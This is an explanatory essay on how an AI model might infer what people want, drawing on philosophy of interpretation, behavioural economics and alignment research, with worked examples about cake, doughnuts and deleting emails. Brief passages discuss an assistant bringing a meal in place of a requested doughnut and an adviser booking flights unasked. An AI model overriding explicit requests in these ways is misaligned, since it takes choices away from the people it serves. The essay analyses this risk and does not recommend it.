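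Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, extends the point to everything people have written. An algorithm could treat all psychology papers and novels as things that people happened to write, and predict them perfectly without taking any of them as true. He compares this with hearing a speech by a dishonest politician. He also denies that his result implies radical scepticism. In his optimistic scenario, a designer labels a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the algorithm learns enough from them to use the rest of human writing as evidence. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are so mixed in the brain that the algorithm's categories fail as soon as it moves beyond the labelled examples. More intelligence would not help, because the labels would not contain the distinctions the algorithm needed.

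Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. A guest might eat cake every evening but object when an assistant offers to order it every day. If the guest's preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. Martin expected this to reduce the number of labels a designer needs, though not to zero. The comparison shows that at least one response is biased, but not which one. The guest may be weak-willed about cake, or may love it and object because objecting seems respectable.

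## The view that norms of reason belong in interpretation

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem includes a guest who hates cake and always chooses as badly as possible among the possibilities that behaviour cannot rule out. Some philosophers deny that such a guest could exist. In their view, wanting something is partly a tendency to do what would bring it about, so somebody who never acted to avoid cake would not want to avoid it. On this view, an observer who assumes that people are largely rational adds nothing unwarranted, because without that assumption there would be no intent to find.

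### Rationality as part of having a mind

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued this way about speakers of an unknown language. Suppose a speaker utters the same sentence whenever it starts to rain. An interpreter who knew what the speaker believed could work out what the sentence means, and one who knew the meaning could work out the belief, but the interpreter starts with neither. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and can then work out the meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, the assumption that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together, and correspondence, the assumption that they mostly fit the world. Davidson also thought that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", a remark quoted in *Davidson's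 philosophy of language of the field linguist*.

*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* objects that nothing Davidson says about interpretation supports the view of the mind he starts from. A detective may need to assume that most witnesses are honest to begin an investigation, but this does not make them honest. The paper leaves open whether Davidson's view of the mind is correct.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the assumption a different basis. He imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. He answers with six principles, which he regards as common-sense platitudes about persons. According to the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, his act has the highest expected utility of those open to him. According to the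 Principle of Charity, Karl should believe what he ought to believe and want what he ought to want.

Lewis finds two claims in these platitudes. The first, a definition, is that something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less fits the principles. The second, an empirical claim, is that nearly every human being has such a system. He also held that if somebody proved that two quite different interpretations fit all the known constraints perfectly, that would show a constraint was missing. A follower of Lewis could read Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem this way, concluding that because behaviour alone permits opposite accounts of the guest, the idea of wanting must contain more than behaviour.

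Suppose an observer applies the Rationalization Principle by giving the contrary guest a probability of zero, a guest who chooses well 0.95, and a guest who takes cake by a fixed rule 0.05. If wanting cake and wanting to avoid it start out equally likely, seeing the guest take one slice raises the probability that the guest wants cake to about 0.95. On Lewis's account, the zero follows from what "want" means rather than from an estimate of how common contrary guests are, just as the meaning of "bachelor" rules out married bachelors.

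But Lewis requires people to fit the principles only for the most part. His principles rule out a guest who is contrary about everything. A guest who wants to avoid cake but gives in every evening is an ordinary person with a weakness, and the definition of wanting does not determine how common such people are. An assistant is far more likely to meet this guest than one who is contrary about everything.

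Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turns the assumption of rationality into a method of prediction, which he calls the intentional stance (Armstrong has described his own framework as an intentional stance too). An observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Observers start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as they learn more. They credit people with familiar basic desires, such as survival, food, comfort and entertainment, and attribute a bizarre or harmful one only if they have a special explanation for it. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense. Whether somebody has a belief is therefore an objective matter, but an observer can discover it only by using this method.

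### How much rationality, and measured against whom

People often reason badly and still have beliefs. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes an astronaut who sends a spacecraft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. The explanation makes sense, yet an ideally rational agent could not have made the mistake. Stich also describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives two cents too little change. Stich's first thought is that the boy can't yet add well in his head, whereas Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, people look for missing information or unusual goals before they question somebody's rationality.

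Stich suggested that Dennett could allow for imperfect agents, each with particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning, and use data to find out which of them a given person resembles. Dennett had doubts about this, and compared setting a permitted level of error to adding a rule to chess that allows a limited number of illegal moves per game. He later accepted that people learn from experience how others tend to go wrong, but insisted that this knowledge rests on a normative framework.

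The rationality parameter β works much like Dennett's chess rule, because it sets how many bad choices a person can make and still count as pursuing a goal. Charity supports a positive β over a negative one, but it does not determine whether β should be 0.2 or 1, and that choice affects how confident an observer can be about somebody's goal. To choose a value, a designer has to look at how people behave, as supporters of the empirical view recommend.

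Richard Grandy proposed a different standard, the principle of humanity, in his 1973 article *Reference, Meaning and Belief*. Lander University describes Davidson's principle as maximising truth and Grandy's as maximising intelligibility. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a martini is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him, and he is a philosopher. An interpreter who tried to make as many of Paul's beliefs true as possible would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. An interpreter following the principle of humanity would instead attribute to Paul the mistake that anyone would have made in his place.

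Lewis makes a similar allowance in his improved version of charity, which ascribes to Karl the errors we would have made with Karl's evidence and training. This suits an assistant well. For example, a principal who asks for "the key on the hook", not knowing that somebody has swapped the keys, wants the one that used to hang there.

Stich goes further and drops rationality as the standard. On his account, people measure others against themselves. He compares two imaginary safety officers at a factory. Oscar fails to prevent an explosion because nobody could have seen the danger in his data without a theorem that a mathematician proved six months later. Otto has memorised the rule that he must order an evacuation when a red light comes on, but he sees the light and says that it never occurred to him to order one. Both fall short of perfect rationality, but people find only Otto's explanation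 unbelievable, because they cannot imagine making his mistake.

If Stich is right, interpretation assumes that the principal resembles the interpreter, which is a factual claim and often false. Stich accepts that, on his account, this kind of explanation does not cover people who think very differently from the interpreter. That limits its use for an assistant that serves small children as well as adults, or people from many cultures. A defender of norms can add that people sometimes recognise their own habits of thought as bad, so they must be using some standard besides resemblance to themselves.

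Dennett sometimes looked to evolution for that standard, since one might expect natural selection to favour creatures that reason well. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs over true ones. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food will believe many falsehoods about what is poisonous, but may live longer as a result. Stich also doubts that "ought to believe" has a clear general meaning, for example when we ask whether Nixon ought to have believed that he would not be impeached.

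### Which desires make sense

The norms discussed so far concern how well people pursue what they want, but an observer cannot work out what people want from these norms alone. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate accounts gives a person a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else. The person maximises this reward perfectly, so the Rationalization Principle does not rule the account out. To reject it, an observer has to judge the want itself, on the grounds that nobody has a reason to care about doing exactly what they were going to do anyway.

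Robert Williams argues in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) that the best interpretation of a person makes them responsive to good reasons, not merely consistent. Suppose somebody fills a glass at a tap and drinks from it. They may believe the glass holds water and want water, or believe it holds paint and want paint. Both pairs of belief and desire are consistent and predict the same movements. The first is better because the person saw water come out of the tap, which is a good reason to believe the glass holds water, and because thirst is a good reason to drink it.

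This brings substantive values into interpretation, because what counts as a good reason for wanting something depends on what is worth wanting. An interpreter who applies Williams's test is therefore using the second of the three meanings of "normative" set out at the start. Nobody will object to the judgment that paint is not worth drinking, but people will object to other judgments of this kind. Suppose a principal says, "Don't book me anything on a Saturday," and may be keeping the Sabbath or avoiding weekend fares. An interpreter who thinks that religious observance gives people no good reasons will favour the explanation about fares.

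Stich gives a milder example, a man named Brown who collects spiders. The spiders have no economic value, and Brown doesn't find them pretty and dislikes hot weather, but he gives up his holiday to look for one in the Nevada desert. Nobody would say that he ought to want the spider. If an observer may attribute only the desires that a person ought to have, then Brown does not want it, which is absurd.

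Dennett's account can partly accommodate Brown, because he stresses that people can state desires that nobody could have guessed. His example is an order for a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and half a bottle of white Burgundy. Stating a desire can also make it look more exact than it was. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked, "How many?" People giving instructions often have to specify more than they care about, and an assistant that treats every detail as a firm wish will misread them.

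Under Lewis's Principle of Charity, Karl ought to want what we want, or perhaps what we would have wanted in his place. Lewis answers the objection that this is only our opinion by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" He is right that interpreters can't step outside their own views of what is reasonable, but they can still discover that someone else's views differ. Lewis allows for this in his improved principle, where he looks for basic values that Karl and his interpreters share and expects only an approximate match, since Karl's upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel.

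Lewis's problem also differs from an assistant's. Lewis asks what makes an interpretation correct, given every physical fact about Karl, so charity is needed only to settle what those facts leave open. An assistant with only one sentence about Saturdays to go on has far more to settle, and data on how many principals keep the Sabbath would help it more than a judgment about whether they should. Someone who accepts Williams's account of what wanting is can therefore still use an empirical prior to guess what a particular principal wants.

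### Preferences built from reasons

Some AI researchers also make the case for norms in interpretation. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the usual picture of people as noisy maximisers of a utility function leaves out their reasons. They accept that people's mistakes follow patterns, but doubt that researchers can list every bias. They propose resource rationality, which explains many apparent errors as a sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Acting from habit, for example, saves the effort of planning.

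Jacob and colleagues' thinking budgets, described earlier, rest on the same idea, which a supporter of the empirical view could adopt simply because it predicts well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also find it attractive as a norm. It is a way to make sense of people as rational while allowing for their mistakes. It gives more weight to decisions people reached after longer thought, so it comes closer to how they would act if they were more reflective and better informed.

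They suggest that resource rationality may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem where a preference for simple explanations does not. Resource rationality does exclude the contrary guest, because nobody saves effort by seeking out the worst option. But it is still an assumption that behaviour does not establish, and the extra weight on long deliberation is open to challenge, because people sometimes talk themselves out of a good first impulse.

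Utility functions also force every pair of options into a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equally good. If they lean each way half the time, the Boltzmann rule gives both options the same value. If the democracy then offers a small grant worth 1 unit of utility, the rule at β = 1 predicts that the person will choose to stay 73% of the time. But someone who can't compare freedom with security may be just as torn as before, and the model would wrongly infer that the money means nothing to them.

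A deeper objection is that a preference ranks options without giving the reasons for the ranking. A principal who takes the train instead of flying may be saving money, avoiding emissions or afraid of heights, and an assistant that has recorded only the preference can't tell whether to suggest a coach or a cheaper flight next time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options separately by each of their values, weighs those values against one another where they can, and then decides. The second stage produces preferences, which may be incomplete. Inferring intent then means working backwards through these stages, although they warn that decisions alone may reveal too little about the values behind them.

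### Standards for an assistant's role

If people construct their preferences as they go, those preferences can change with the setting and over time. Telling an assistant to satisfy them would not specify which ones to serve, and might give it an incentive to change them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would allow for the possibility that it is wrong about what somebody wants. When two options are incomparable, it would help the person make an informed choice rather than pretend to know which is better. It would leave people free to change their values, would not manipulate them, and might refuse a request to harm others.

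They argue that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers, and training makes the system more likely to give the kind they favour. These people usually judge what makes a good response, for example by how well it follows the instructions. Their judgments may have little to do with what they would want for themselves, though developers often describe the process as learning human preferences.

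The law has long had standards of this kind for people who act on others' behalf. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, owes loyalty and care to the principal, the person they act for. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) explain that the law imposes these duties where the agent has power or expertise that the principal lacks and no contract could specify in advance everything the agent should do. They ask designers to identify an AI system's setting and its principals, assess those principals' best interests, and make the system loyal to them. They place the choice of inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learning system to favour some explanations of its data over others, under the duty of care. A prior over goals and a rationality model are such assumptions, so on this approach a designer would owe the principal care in choosing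 them.

Their example of a specific duty of care is the prudent investor rule, which holds trustees to modern portfolio theory. Suppose a client says she wants a steady income but has put all her savings into one company's shares. A model that took her choices at face value might infer that she likes risk and buy more. An adviser following the rule would tell her that the shares do not suit her aim. This suggests that correcting a principal's inconsistencies can be part of an adviser's duty.

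How far the duty extends depends on what counts as an inconsistency. If a client prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 for each swap, three swaps leave her back where she started but £3 poorer. Clearly, an adviser should warn her. Suppose instead that she can't rank a job in Leeds against one in Lyon, even if the Leeds job comes with a £500 bonus. She might swap Leeds with the bonus for Lyon, and later swap Lyon for Leeds without it, losing £500. An adviser who insists on complete preferences would make her put a number on each job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with decision theorists who see nothing irrational in being unable to rank the two. She can avoid the loss by never accepting an offer worse than one she has already turned down, so an adviser who pointed this out would save her £500 without ranking the jobs for her.

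A fiduciary standard can also conflict with following instructions. Herd's employee was quite sure that the boss wanted a vacation but did not arrange one unasked. An adviser with a duty to serve the boss's best interests has some reason to raise the subject, and a less restrained adviser might book the flights without asking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues guard against this by asking assistants to respect autonomy and not try to optimise anyone's life, which is a further value judgment about how much help is too much.

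### Who writes the standard

An assistant with a standard for good assistance must still infer what the principal wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it must still learn each user's preferences, separately from learning how to help. Suppose a standard requires the assistant to ask whenever it has more than a 10% chance of bringing the wrong key. In the two-key example with equal priors, an assistant built with β = 1 asks, while one built with β = 5 doesn't. Each meets the standard by its own estimate, and only evidence about how the principal chooses paths can show which value of β is right.

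Whoever writes the standard also has to make value judgments. If a good assistant puts a person's values ahead of their immediate requests, the writer must decide when a request departs from those values. If an adviser corrects inconsistencies, the writer must decide which ones need correcting. An explicit standard exposes the judgments that critics found hidden in a rationality model, but it does not remove them.

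Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards, and they count openness as an advantage. Members of the public can argue about whether an assistant should warn people before a bad investment much more easily than they can argue about a value of β. They are also likely to agree on such principles more easily than on a single ranking of all outcomes. In the researchers' view, a simple majority vote would not be enough. If most of the people who judge a system's answers fail to notice a form of discrimination, the system will learn to overlook it too, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest sometimes giving more weight to the people the harm would affect most.

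If negotiations fail, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that each party can use an assistant that follows its own standards, as long as the system has little effect on outsiders. Where it could seriously harm others, they concede that disagreement is more dangerous, and hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety rules. They also propose using norms that people would agree to if they bargained, without holding actual talks. Developers would then have to predict what people would accept, again from what those people say and do. To do this, developers would need a prior over people's values and a model of how people reason about a bargain, and would have to decide which objections to treat as mistakes.

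## Whether a departure from the model is a mistake or a different goal

When someone acts against a model's prediction, the modeller can conclude that the person made a mistake or had a different goal. Supporters of the empirical view expect data to show which explanation is right. Their opponents reply that the modeller has to decide between them before the data can show anything. People who change their minds as a reward gets closer are a good test case, because psychologists have a precise formula for this behaviour.

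### A doughnut now or a better meal later

The formula is hyperbolic discounting, which came up earlier with the choice between $100 and $110. In its simplest form:

value at the time of choosing = full value / (1 + delay)

Suppose a doughnut has a full value of 6 and a healthier meal has a full value of 10, but the meal always takes one step longer to arrive.

| Steps until the doughnut | Doughnut | Meal | Choice |
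|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.00 | Meal |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.50 | Meal |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.33 | Meal |
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.00 | Doughnut |

The person plans to have the meal until the doughnut is within reach, and then takes the doughnut. Someone who discounted at a constant rate would never switch. If each step of delay removed 30% of a reward's value, the meal would be worth 7 and the doughnut 6 at the counter, and 2.40 and 2.06 three steps earlier, which is the same ratio. A modeller who assumed constant discounting would have to treat one of the person's two choices as noise.

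The table predicts the person's choices, but at least two accounts of what they want fit it. On the temptation account, the person wants the meal, which is worth 10 to them against 6 for the doughnut, and they make a mistake when they choose the doughnut because it is near. On the changing-wants account, each row shows what the person wants at that moment, and they make no mistake. Both accounts put the same numbers into the same choice rule, so they give every choice the same probability. At β = 1, both predict a 62% chance that the person chooses the meal from three steps away and a 73% chance that they choose the doughnut at the counter.

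Now the person stands at the counter and asks an assistant for a doughnut. The assistant will bring the meal if it accepts the temptation account and serves the goal it has inferred, or the doughnut if it accepts the changing-wants account.

As with the guest and the cake, an assistant cannot learn which account is right by watching more of these choices. Suppose it gives the temptation account a probability of 25%. Bringing the meal gains 4 if that account is right and loses 1 if the person's wants have changed, for an average gain of 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25. An assistant that averaged over goals as CLIPS does would therefore bring the meal and withhold the doughnut, although it thinks the person probably wants the doughnut. It would do the same whenever it gave the temptation account a probability above 20%. This threshold assumes that full values and discounted values belong on one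 scale, which the person's choices do not establish.

*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) lists six accounts of a closely related pattern, in which people count everything after the present moment at a fixed fraction of its value. If the fraction is half, the doughnut again wins by 6 to 5 at the counter and loses by 3 to 5 at any distance. One of the six is the temptation account. Another says that planning for the meal is the mistake, because the person's true values halve with every step of delay, which makes the doughnut the better choice at any distance, and only an irrational anxiety about the future leads them to plan otherwise. In a third, a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer bargain inside the same person. In a fourth, the person dislikes being tempted, so they might be better off if nobody offered them the doughnut.

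These accounts predict the same choices but have different implications for the person's welfare. Brain scans may not distinguish them either. Researchers have found that immediate and delayed rewards activate different regions, but Bernheim points out that activity in one region could be a sign of temptation and activity in the other could equally be a sign of excessive worry about the future, so the scan does not show which region reflects the person's preference.

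### Alice, Beth and the restaurants

Once a modeller has decided what counts as a preference, choices can still reveal a good deal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people walking across a grid to lunch. The model multiplies a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where a higher k means steeper discounting, and assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann rule.

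The model includes naive planners, who don't foresee that their ranking of the options will change, and sophisticated planners, who predict their later choices correctly. In the doughnut example, a naive planner three steps away prefers the meal to the doughnut, expects to keep that preference, and takes the path that passes the doughnut. A sophisticated planner knows that this path will end with the doughnut, which is worth 1.50 from there. A detour that avoids the doughnut and delays the meal by one step is worth 10/6 = 1.67, so the sophisticated planner takes it. If the detour added two steps, the meal would be worth only 1.43, and the same planner would knowingly head for the doughnut.

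Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two walkers. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe but eats at a doughnut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop. Alice's behavior is puzzling whichever place she prefers, because she doesn't go on to the cafe, and another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started.

To explain such routes, the model jointly infers how much the person values each restaurant, how steeply they discount, how noisy their choices are, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and which places they believe are open. Each starts with a uniform prior over a limited range. If Alice knows the area and the two doughnut shops are equally good, the model infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, because she set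 out for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop. If a noodle shop along Beth's route is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe.

In another example, the same person chooses doughnuts twice and the cafe once, taking the long route to the cafe. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the visit to the cafe as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. This probability is higher if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely.

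The researchers then compared the model with human judgments. In one experiment, 120 participants had seen the walker take efficient routes to the cafe and knew that the walker had accurate information. They gave their highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In another experiment, 71 participants without this background wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that Alice did not know about the nearer doughnut shop or preferred the other branch. The model also ranked such explanations above temptation, because temptation produces these routes only if the restaurants' values fall within a narrow range.

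Of 50 participants, 54% judged that the person who chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 0.59, but it is weak support because the margin of error was 7 points either way, which includes an even split. The result does suggest that many people do not simply assume that others prefer whatever they choose most often.

The data in these examples counted against the idea that Alice was heading efficiently for the nearest doughnut, and they tied her possible tastes to her possible discount rates. But the modellers had decided in advance that "preference" means a restaurant's value before discounting, which makes discounting a bias. Someone who thinks Alice's wants changed could accept every number in the results and say that she wanted the cafe when she set out and a doughnut when she reached the shop. Participants' agreement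 with the model shows that the researchers' use of "preference" is common. Evans and colleagues themselves want alternatives to human judgment as the standard for testing such models.

### Judging welfare without a true preference

Economists need an answer to the same question, because they usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they would choose. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to keep this standard without assuming that people's choices reflect consistent preferences. In their framework, option A is better for a person than option B only if the person never chooses B when both are available, regardless of circumstances such as the time of the choice, the wording and the default.

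The framework does not rank the doughnut against the meal, because the person picks the doughnut at some distances and the meal at others. It can still rank other pairs. If the person always takes the meal over a stale doughnut, an assistant can safely conclude that the meal is better for them. Bernheim and Rangel proved that these rankings never form a cycle, however erratic the choices.

Many economists would prefer to decide between the doughnut and the meal by discarding the choice made at the counter, because they think people control themselves better from a distance. Bernheim answers that one could as easily discard the earlier choice, since people may think about a reward too abstractly beforehand and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them, and he writes that "neither position is obviously superior."

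He does allow for one kind of mistake, in which the person misunderstood the facts. An economist may leave such a choice out. Suppose a person chooses one option after hearing a description and a different one when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice made from the spoken description is the better guide. Bernheim and Rangel extended this reasoning to addiction. They cited neuroscientific evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user sees things associated with the drug. They concluded that choices users make away from those cues, such as attempts to commit themselves in advance, are better guides to their welfare. Similarly, an assistant could treat a request for a doughnut as a mistake if the person wrongly believed the kitchen had run out of the meal. The person in the table, however, knows what both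 options are and when they will arrive.

### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise a more ambitious programme, in which economists try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without error. They call this "preference purification". In their view, it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes every inconsistency. Psychologists have found no such agent, and economists who rely on it do not explain how it would form its preferences.

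One of their examples, a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, resembles the doughnut case. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. The hour of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices look inconsistent. But the inconsistency does not show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

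Infante and colleagues then imagine a person whose reasoning has no faults. Joe, an ordinary man, chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows everything about the pleasure of cake and the health benefits of fruit, but these facts may not determine which he should choose. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination towards whichever is more prominent, as Joe does. SuperReasoner could instead invent a fixed ranking for consistency, but it would not be a ranking that Joe already had.

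The critics also direct part of this objection at Bernheim and Rangel, because leaving out suspect choices is a way of purifying the data. As Infante and colleagues describe the framework, a choice can be suspect if something impaired the person's ability to do what they desired. That test might exclude the choice of the doughnut, but an economist would have to know what the person desired before applying it.

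Bernheim's 2008 account offers an answer. He separates working out what the options are from choosing among them, and looks for mistakes only in the first task. We can check whether somebody could read the menu without a theory of their true preferences. He also says that his framework can be used even if people have no true preferences, so it does not need an inner rational agent. This is a good defence, but it works by leaving the doughnut case unresolved, so an assistant that followed it would have no grounds for calling either choice an error.

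*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to save more of the programme by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is roughly how well somebody reasons, from structural rationality, which is roughly whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that economists can explain purification in structural terms without imagining a flawless reasoner inside anyone. But the person at the counter could become consistent by giving up either doughnuts or the plan to eat well, so consistency alone does not tell an assistant which to bring. Thoma (2021) holds that economists who want to avoid paternalism must fundamentally rethink the normative basis of their welfare measures before accounts like these become even minimally plausible. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden maintains that most work in the field still assumes an inner rational agent, and argues for putting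 people's opportunities before their welfare.

The critics also concede that some choices are probably mistakes, such as choosing a more expensive energy tariff when the tariffs are complicated and the product is the same, since nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Infante and colleagues also find it perhaps reasonable to describe drug users who repeatedly try to quit as having two systems in conflict. And they accept that professionals sometimes have to resolve inconsistencies in data. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's conflicting answers to a survey. The doctor can fit a consistent set of preferences to those answers and act on it, provided that nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted. A designer who fits a single reward function to a principal's conflicting choices could likewise avoid claiming to have discovered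 what the principal really wants.

### Regret, self-binding and reflection

The temptation and changing-wants accounts predict the same choices between the doughnut and the meal, but other behavior is also relevant. People say afterwards whether they are glad, try to restrict their own later choices, and sometimes reconsider when they have time to think. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model based only on how much this person smokes could predict their behavior well and still be wrong about what they value. Someone else might smoke just as much without regretting it or wanting to stop. An assistant that treated the two alike would be ignoring evidence that most people would find important.

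This evidence can also favour the choice made in the moment. Suppose a wedding guest orders a salad weeks ahead, but sees the cake on the day, eats it and remains delighted with that choice for years. If the guest also decides, on reflection, that they ordered the salad out of needless worry, it would be odd to insist that they really wanted the salad.

But each sign can be interpreted another way, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. Regret usually comes when the pleasure of the doughnut is over and only its bad effects remain, so it may reflect another change in what the person wants. Beth's detour, an attempt to bind herself, shows that she foresaw what she would do near the doughnuts and disliked the prospect. On the changing-wants account, the earlier Beth got what she wanted by preventing the later Beth from getting what she would want. The absence of such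 attempts shows little, because a naive planner like Alice sees no need for them.

Reflection seems the most promising guide, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave a well-known example of it. He considered two pairs of gambles devised by Maurice Allais:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000 with an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

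Savage at first preferred the certain $500,000 in the first pair and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second, a combination that violates expected utility theory. He then pictured each gamble as a draw from 100 lottery tickets. In each pair, 89 tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only the other 11 matter, and on those tickets the two pairs offer identical choices. Savage decided he would rather have $500,000 for certain than a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error.

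Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with Savage's reflections, but they doubt that his answer was the only correct one. He could have restored consistency by reversing his first preference instead. He also began from a commitment to the theory, and someone without that commitment might have kept both original preferences. An assistant can learn what a person concludes on reflection, but that does not establish that the conclusion should overrule the person's earlier inclinations.

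Bernheim explains why letting principals decide which of their own choices should count does not settle the matter when those choices change with time. The principal has to decide before reaching the counter, and so from the same distance at which they planned to have the meal. They will probably say that the plan should count if an assistant asks three steps away, and that the doughnut should count if it asks at the counter. Letting them choose when to be asked raises the same problem, because that choice could also depend on when they make it.

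Designers can still have good reasons for giving one of these signs authority. People who have tried several times to stop smoking may be grateful for an assistant that remembers this, and a fiduciary duty of the kind Benthall and Shekman describe might require it to speak up. But these reasons concern how to treat people whose choices conflict, and a designer needs them even when the only aim is to follow instructions. Suppose a principal says on Monday, "Don't bring me doughnuts this week, whatever I say later," and asks for one on Thursday. The principal understood and meant both instructions. The designer has to choose between letting the latest instruction win and letting people bind themselves in advance, and either rule favours one of the principal's choices over the other.

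## Whose goals the prior treats as likely

The doughnut case was about how people choose. A designer must also choose a prior over goals, and that choice affects some principals more than others, because an assistant recognises a goal more readily when the goal has a high prior. Giving every goal the same prior seems neutral.

Suppose a principal tells an assistant, "Clear out my old emails," which could mean either archiving or deleting them. People who want deletion are three times as likely to use these words as people who want archiving. If each goal has a prior of 0.5, the posterior for deletion is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

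### How the list of goals changes an even prior

As in the tea and coffee example, this result depends on how the designer lists the goals. Suppose the email program can archive emails into one folder, into a folder for each year, or into a file on the principal's computer. If all three fit the words equally well and the designer gives deletion and each way of archiving the same prior, the posterior for deletion falls to 3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.50. If the designer instead keeps archiving as one goal and splits deletion into moving emails to the bin and erasing them for good, the total posterior for deletion rises to 0.86.

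The designer could keep a prior of 0.5 for archiving as a whole and divide it among the three ways of archiving, which would leave the posterior probability of deletion at 0.75. But that prior is even over the two-goal list and uneven over the four-goal list, and nothing about the principal shows which list should have the even prior.

Even priors rest on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which holds that possibilities are equally probable if there is no reason to favour any of them. John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle this name in 1921, showed that it can lead to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour might consider only red and not red, and give each a probability of one half. The same reasoning gives one half to black and one half to blue, so the probabilities of the three colours add up to more than one. Keynes proposed applying the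 principle only to possibilities that do not split into further ones of the same kind. Archiving does split, and a designer could go on to distinguish yearly folders from monthly ones. The designer could sensibly stop at the distinctions that matter to the principal, but the assistant is still trying to find out which those are.

When the unknown part of a goal is a quantity, there is no list of goals to refine, and the probabilities under an even prior depend on how the quantity is measured. Suppose the principal wants to clear old emails and has some age in mind beyond which an email counts as old. The mailbox goes back ten years and holds 10,000 emails, 8,000 of them from the last five years. The chance that the principal wants to clear only emails more than five years old is 50% if the prior is even over cut-off dates, but 20% if it is even over the number of emails to clear.

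CLIPS could use an even prior over gems without this difficulty because its maze contained exactly four, but an inbox has no fixed list of goals. Some newer assistants have a language model write one. In *BALAR*, Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) describe a program in which the model proposes ways in which a request is unclear, lists possible values for each, and labels every value likely, neutral or unlikely. The program turns the labels into weights and divides each weight by the total. Deletion would start at a probability of 0.25 if the model listed it with three ways of archiving and labelled all four neutral, but at 0.50 if the model listed only one way of archiving.

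The program can also add a new respect to its list during the conversation if its questions are not reducing the uncertainty fast enough. On a test of medical diagnosis, switching this off lowered accuracy from 68% to 59%. The test had 140 cases, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the drop suggests that the original list sometimes left out something important.

### Accuracy on average and fairness to the minority

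A designer could set the prior by counting what people want instead of choosing an even one. Suppose 90% of principals want their old emails archived and 10% want them deleted. The posterior for deletion is then (0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.25. This estimate is calibrated, because a quarter of the principals who give the instruction do want deletion.

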